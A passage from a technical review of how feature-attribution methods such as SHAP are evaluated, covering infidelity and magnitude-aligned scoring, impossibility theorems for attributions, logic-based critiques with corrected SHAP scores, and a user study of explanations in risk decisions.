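| Sets that the test removes | Attributions with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| All features at once | Any that sum to 16 |
| One feature at a time | 10, 10, 6 |
| Each single feature and each pair, equally often | 7, 7, 8 |
| The same sets, with the attributions required to sum to 16 | 5, 5, 6 |

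Yeh and colleagues prove that minimizing infidelity gives the Shapley values if the tester weights the sets as Kernel SHAP does. Those weights include an infinite weight on removing everything, which forces the attributions to sum to the resulting change in output, as the efficiency axiom requires. The last two rows show that without this requirement, attributions of 7, 7 and 8 have a lower total squared error (40) than the Shapley values, but they sum to 22. Infidelity recovers the Shapley values only when efficiency is built into the test. A tester who uses Kernel SHAP's weights has therefore adopted the axioms in another form, and any other weights need a different justification. Sarpong and Commey describe an underlying tension between accuracy at the input itself and average accuracy over the altered inputs.

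In practice, even infidelity does not always test whether the amounts are right. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) multiplies all the attributions by the common factor that fits best before it computes the error, so attributions of 50, 50 and 60 get the same score as 5, 5 and 6.

Walker and colleagues' magnitude-aligned scoring, or MAS, is closest to the ordinary curves. At each step it compares the model's output, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with the share of the total attribution assigned to the features added so far. An insertion test subtracts the gap from the score, and a deletion test, where lower is better, adds it. In the running example, C accounts for 37.5 percent of the Shapley values and produces 37.5 percent of the output when it is added first, so that step has no penalty. If the attributions are instead 0.01, 0.01 and 100, C accounts for nearly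 all of the total but still produces 37.5 percent of the output, so the penalty is large.

In Walker and colleagues' experiments, adding a constant to every attribution changed the MAS scores by 20 to 28 percent but did not change the ordinary scores. MAS also ranked methods more consistently from image to image in most of their tests. Their argument that its rankings are better is less convincing. On a picture of a warplane, the ordinary insertion test scored a noisy map slightly above a sharper one, 0.992 to 0.975, while MAS gave the noisy map 0.809 and the sharper one 0.908. The noisy map may be worse, but sharpness describes how a map looks to people, and the classifier may respond to scattered pixels.

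MAS uses shares, so it ignores the overall scale of the attributions. It also conflicts with symmetry. Removing A, then C, then B from the running example lowers the output by 10, 6 and 0. Attributions of 10 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C match these falls exactly, so they incur no penalty. This order also has the lowest possible deletion curve, so these attributions get the best possible MAS deletion score, better than that of the Shapley values, even though they give A all the credit for what A and B do together.

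### No list of numbers is right for every reduced input

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) prove in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* that attributions cannot, in general, both satisfy efficiency and predict the output correctly whichever features are removed. They use "consistency" to mean that a single explanation serves for the full input and for every reduced version of it, which is different from the axiom of the same name.

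They illustrate the problem with a system that recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive test results and attributes 1, 1 and 2 units to those results. A doctor asks what the system would recommend without the third result. Subtracting that result's attribution from the total gives 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and now attributes 1.5 units to each of the remaining results.

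The running example behaves in the same way. The Shapley values imply an output of 5 if only A is kept, but the model gives 0. If we compute new Shapley values for the input with only A, A's attribution drops from 5 to 0. Both sets of values satisfy efficiency, each for its own input.

In the proof, an explanation is a simple function g that people can read, such as a sum with one term per feature. If the same g is used for every reduced input and equals the model's output on each of them, then g and the model are the same function, so the model is itself simple enough to read. A model that is too complex to read therefore needs either more than one explanation or an explanation that is inaccurate on some inputs.

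SHAP keeps its explanation exact for the full input and accepts errors elsewhere. The alternative is to spread the errors out. Among all functions that add one term per feature to a constant, the best fit to the eight outputs of the running example, with equal weights, is

$$g = -2.5 + 5a + 5b + 6c$$

where a, b and c are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The Shapley values are wrong by 5 for four of the eight sets, while this function is wrong by 2.5 for all eight, including the full input, for which it gives 13.5 instead of 16. Its total squared error is half as large, 50 instead of 100, so it is better on average and worse for the prediction that the user asked about.

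A more complicated explanation can match all eight outputs if it includes a term for A and B together, as 10ab + 6c does. Zhang, He and colleagues fit functions with terms for pairs or triples of features, using Harmonica, an existing algorithm by Elad Hazan, Adam Klivans and Yang Yuan. In their tests on film reviews and photographs, it usually predicted the outputs for reduced inputs more accurately than SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients did. Their largest reported gain is an error 31.8 times smaller than that of Integrated Gradients, on photographs with at most one of 16 regions masked. They got that result with their own extension of Harmonica, which fits nine separate functions to different groups of reduced inputs, so the gain reflects extra terms and extra explanations rather than a better way of choosing one number per feature.

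## Do the axioms answer the questions people ask of an explanation?

A refused loan applicant wants to know what to change, and a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. People often use SHAP values to answer both questions, although neither is about dividing a prediction fairly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The paper proves that such conclusions can sometimes be no better than guesses.

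Such a failure can come from the axioms, from the value function, or from using the numbers for something they don't measure. Only a fault in the axioms would be a reason to give them up.

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. The user must choose between two hypotheses after seeing only the attributions. For recourse, or advice on how to change a prediction, the null hypothesis is that raising the feature raises the output, and the alternative is that it does not. For a spurious feature, which the model should ignore, the null hypothesis is that the output stays the same, and the alternative is that it changes by at least ε.

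Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects at random with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no decision rule based on complete and linear attributions can do better:

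$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

"Complete" means the same as "efficient". "Linear" here means that if a model adds up one term per feature, each feature gets the same attribution as if its term were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. For SHAP, the proof covers the background value function, including the special case of a single fixed baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but do not prove it.

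The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second condition, but the theorem does not apply to someone who already knows that the model is linear.

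### Opposite models with the same attribution

The proof constructs models that differ near the input but have the same attribution. Suppose a model has one feature, whose value is 0, the user asks about values between −1 and 1, and the baseline is 2. The table gives the outputs of four models, with straight lines between the points:

| Model near the input | f(−1) | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | Attribution, f(0) − f(2) |
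|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises | −1 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 5 |

With one feature, efficiency determines the attribution. A user who sees 0 cannot tell whether the model rises, falls or is flat. If the user rejects the null hypothesis with probability p after seeing 0, then specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p, which proves the inequality. The first and last rows show the reverse problem, where models that are identical near the input have different attributions. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, because a model can ignore all but one of them.

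The proof uses only one consequence of the axioms, that a feature acting alone receives the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline output. It therefore also applies to other methods with this property, such as the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, neither of which is efficient in general. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls efficiency "overly restrictive" and keeps only linearity, but dropping efficiency does not by itself enable a method to answer these questions.

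A deletion test would not have helped either. It would replace the feature's value with 2 and record the fall in output, which is 0 for the rising, falling and flat models in the first three rows. The test would therefore confirm the attribution of 0 in each case.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that uses top-k masks to learn scores for a language model's internal components. The scores are neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not cover them. But the method always gives a score of zero when run on a single variable, so it could not distinguish any of the models in the table.

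An attribution of 0 is correct here because the output is the same at 0 as at the baseline of 2. The mistake is using it to answer the user's question, which was how the output changes between −1 and 1.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, they find that between a quarter and half of the time, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have different signs.

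For example, let n be 2 and let the baseline be −0.87 or 0.87, equally often, so x² averages about 0.75. The attribution is then 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31 percent of the time. With a = 1, the attribution is −0.75 even though raising the feature raises the output.

The proof also assumes that the baseline averages zero, a condition missing from the stated result. Without that condition, the error rate can be much lower. If n is 2 and the baseline is always 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2 percent of the time. Sign errors can be common even in very simple models, but how common depends on the baseline.

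### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested real networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. To find the true answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction, in 20 steps.

For recourse, an attribution above a threshold was taken to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. For spurious features, a large absolute attribution was taken to mean that the output was sensitive to the feature. Each task was tested with 40 thresholds. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

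The poor recourse results are partly due to how the test uses the attributions. In the linear version of the income example, the average is 40 hours of work a week. Someone who works 50 hours gets an attribution of 5 and someone who works 30 gets −5, but an extra hour would raise the estimate for both. A test based on the sign of the attribution would therefore be close to guessing even for many linear models. Dividing the attribution by the difference from the average would give the correct weight of half a point per hour.

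The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. A baseline with every feature at its minimum generally did better than one with every feature at its average. With the minimum baseline, no feature value is below its baseline value, so in a linear model the sign of each attribution matches the sign of the feature's weight.

The recourse experiment is good evidence against a common way of reading SHAP values, but weaker evidence that the values contain no useful information. The results for spurious features are harder to explain away because that test ignores the sign. Even in that test, though, a feature at its average value gets an attribution of zero if the model is linear, however large the feature's weight.

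### Querying the model directly

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to run the model on nearby inputs. To check for a spurious feature, the user tries n random values within the range of interest, of width δ, and reports a dependence if the output changes for any of them. This never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, the chance of detecting a change of size ε is

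$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

because a bump of height ε must be at least 2ε/L wide. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the change 92 percent of the time. (A bump that peaks at the edge of the range is half as wide, and 11 runs are then needed for a similar chance.) The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a sensitivity of over 90 percent.

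In the tabular experiments, each SHAP explanation combined 500 subsets of features with 100 background cases, which required 50,000 model outputs, while finding the true answer for one feature took 20. For a question about changing one feature, direct querying takes less computation and is more reliable. However, the user has to choose the question in advance, and the guarantee depends on L, which is rarely known for a large network. Direct querying also does not divide a prediction among features, so it cannot replace SHAP for someone who wants that.

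A deletion test is also a query, but it usually moves the feature to a baseline that may be far from the input. A tester could use small changes instead. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that a tester can choose the changes in PGI, the score that adds noise to top-ranked features, so that PGI matches SHAP or LIME exactly and gives that method a perfect score. With small changes around the input, such a test would measure the sensitivity the user wants to know about, but the user could then read it from the model's outputs without any attribution.

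### Replies to the theorem

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, argue that the problem is not specific to SHAP. They assume the user already knows the prediction and the type of model, and call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model could label a random sample of other inputs.

By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size but informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if the functions' slopes and curvature are small. Counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input with a different outcome, are also informative only if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Collecting a finite number of explanations doesn't remove the need for such limits.

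The result for gradients conflicts with Bilodeau and colleagues' claim that gradients can always show whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood. Their proof chooses a neighbourhood for each model separately, but the test has to use the same neighbourhood for every model. However small that neighbourhood is, some model is flat at the input and rises steeply right next to it. Gradients therefore work only if the model's curvature is also limited. They fail in the worst case even though they do not satisfy efficiency, which weakens the case against the axioms.

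*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves that SHAP with the conditional value function can pass every hypothesis test for a class of models if and only if no model in the class has interactions in that value function. This result requires SHAP values for many inputs, because the models in the table above have only one feature, and so no interactions, yet still share an attribution. At x = 0.5, the rising model in the first row has an attribution of 0.5 and the falling one has −0.5, so a second explanation separates them. A plot of one feature's SHAP values across many cases is therefore a better guide to the model's behaviour than the value for one case.

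Enouen and Liu also propose a practical check. The user trains an additive model, which sums one function per feature, on the same data. If this model matches the original model's accuracy or predictions, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that dataset. In their test on bird photographs, the additive model fell far short.

The check is useful as a warning, but passing it guarantees less than the theorem does. In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model outputs x₁. An additive model fits perfectly, yet conditional SHAP gives half the credit to x₂, which the model ignores. Two models can also be equally accurate but work differently, so comparing their predictions is a better check than comparing their accuracy.

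### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues criticise SHAP from the standpoint of logic. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give this small classifier as an example:

| x₁ | x₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), which is in class 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 2 to 1. Its SHAP value is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. Adding x₂ raises the output by 2 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to x₂, even though an input is in class 1 exactly when x₁ is 1.

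The same thing can happen with averages over the data. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs 1 − 6α if x₂ is 0 and 1 + 2α if x₂ is 1. If the four possible inputs are equally common, the SHAP values for (1, 1) are 0 for x₁ and α for x₂, where α can be any number except zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) adds examples with continuous features, including one whose output has a limited slope.

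These critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction. A set guarantees the prediction if fixing the values of its features keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take, and it is smallest if removing any feature would break that guarantee. In the classifier, the only such set contains x₁ alone. The critics consider SHAP misleading when it gives a relevant feature a score of zero or an irrelevant feature a nonzero score.

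In the classifier, the fault is in the value function. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 are class names, so subtracting one from another makes no sense. If v is instead 1 when the class is 1 and 0 otherwise, the same axioms give x₁ 1 and x₂ 0, as the critics want.

This defence does not cover the model with α, whose output can be a real quantity such as a price. In that model, learning x₁ raises the expected output by α if x₂ is unknown and lowers it by α if x₂ is known. These effects average to zero, although x₁ completely determines the output. Zero correctly describes how far x₁ moved the output but is very misleading about whether x₁ determined it. Marques-Silva and colleagues also blame the value function and defend the use of Shapley values.

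A deletion test has the same problem with the classifier. Replacing x₁ with 0 changes the class from 1 to 2, and replacing x₂ with 0 changes nothing. If the test scores a ranking by how far the numerical output falls, the change from 1 to 2 counts as a failure, and the SHAP ranking, with x₂ first, scores higher. If the test checks whether the class is still 1, it identifies x₁. Both SHAP and the deletion test miss the deciding feature unless they measure the predicted class instead of treating the class names as amounts.

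### Corrected SHAP scores and their cost

In 2025, Létoffé and colleagues corrected SHAP scores by keeping the Shapley formula and replacing the value function. The new v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the classifier, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. They prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The corrected scores satisfy all the Shapley axioms with respect to the new value function.

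One drawback of the corrected scores is that calculating them is NP-hard even for certain logical circuits for which ordinary SHAP scores have a fast exact algorithm.

The scores also give less information about how much each feature contributes to the output. In the running example with features A, B and C, guaranteeing an output of 16 requires fixing all three, so each gets ⅓ instead of the SHAP values of 5, 5 and 6. For numerical outputs, the user can set a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. With a tolerance of 6, fixing A and B is enough, because the output is then either 10 or 16. This raises the scores of A and B to ½ each and lowers C's to 0.

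Corrected scores are never negative and add up to 1, so they don't show how far a feature moved the prediction or in which direction. They can also depend on very rare inputs, since a single exception breaks a guarantee.

A program called nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores by sampling orderings of the features. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. This makes it fast, but an input outside the sample could still break the guarantee. In tests, nuSHAP took 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per explanation on ten tabular datasets and 49 seconds on a set of handwritten digits, where SHAP took 281.

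The 2026 paper by Létoffé and colleagues also compares the five highest-ranked features under nuSHAP and SHAP, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list. The average overlap was 0 on the digits, below 0.25 on several tabular datasets, 0.70 on another and 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong given the last two figures. The low overlap elsewhere shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but not which ranking is more useful.

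Létoffé and colleagues also offer a repair that takes less computation. It replaces the model's output with 1 if the class matches that of the explained input and 0 if not, then runs the ordinary SHAP software. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. The modified version isn't guaranteed to avoid this error, because averages can still mislead for models with only two classes. The repair is close to the common practice of explaining the probability of the predicted class, so people who already do that avoid the problem with class names.

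### Do SHAP values help people make decisions?

Someone may also want an explanation to help decide whether to act on a prediction. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested this use with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. They reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. The predictions came from logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees.

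Each case came with an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP, or with none. The versions differed only in how they filled in absent features. The screen showed the four features with the largest absolute attributions and short written reasons. Participants judged whether the case was risky, rated their confidence and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The analysis accounted for case difficulty and participant experience.

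The table gives the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across explanations. The deletion score is the one based on the model's uncertainty, and lower is better.

| How absent features are filled in | Deletion score | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
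| Averages | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.15 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from random cases | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that change the prediction | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

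No version reliably improved accuracy or meaningfully changed decision time. Confidence rose most with the conditional version, where the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58 percent greater than with no explanation. The accuracy figures have standard errors of about 0.14 to 0.23, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Greater confidence without greater accuracy still suggests that explanations may lead people to rely too much on a model. A finding that people follow the model more often when it is wrong would be more direct evidence.

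These results provide little evidence about the axioms, because all eight versions were designed to estimate Shapley values and the study included no other kind of attribution for comparison. The differences in clarity and confidence come from the value functions. The display may also have affected the results, because participants saw only four attributions and could not check that the full list added up to the prediction.

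Choosing a version by its deletion score would not have helped the participants. The version that filled in zeros had the best deletion score but the worst clarity rating, and participants were about as accurate with it as with no explanation. Across individual cases, neither deletion scores nor the other standard measures were positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume they are easier to understand.
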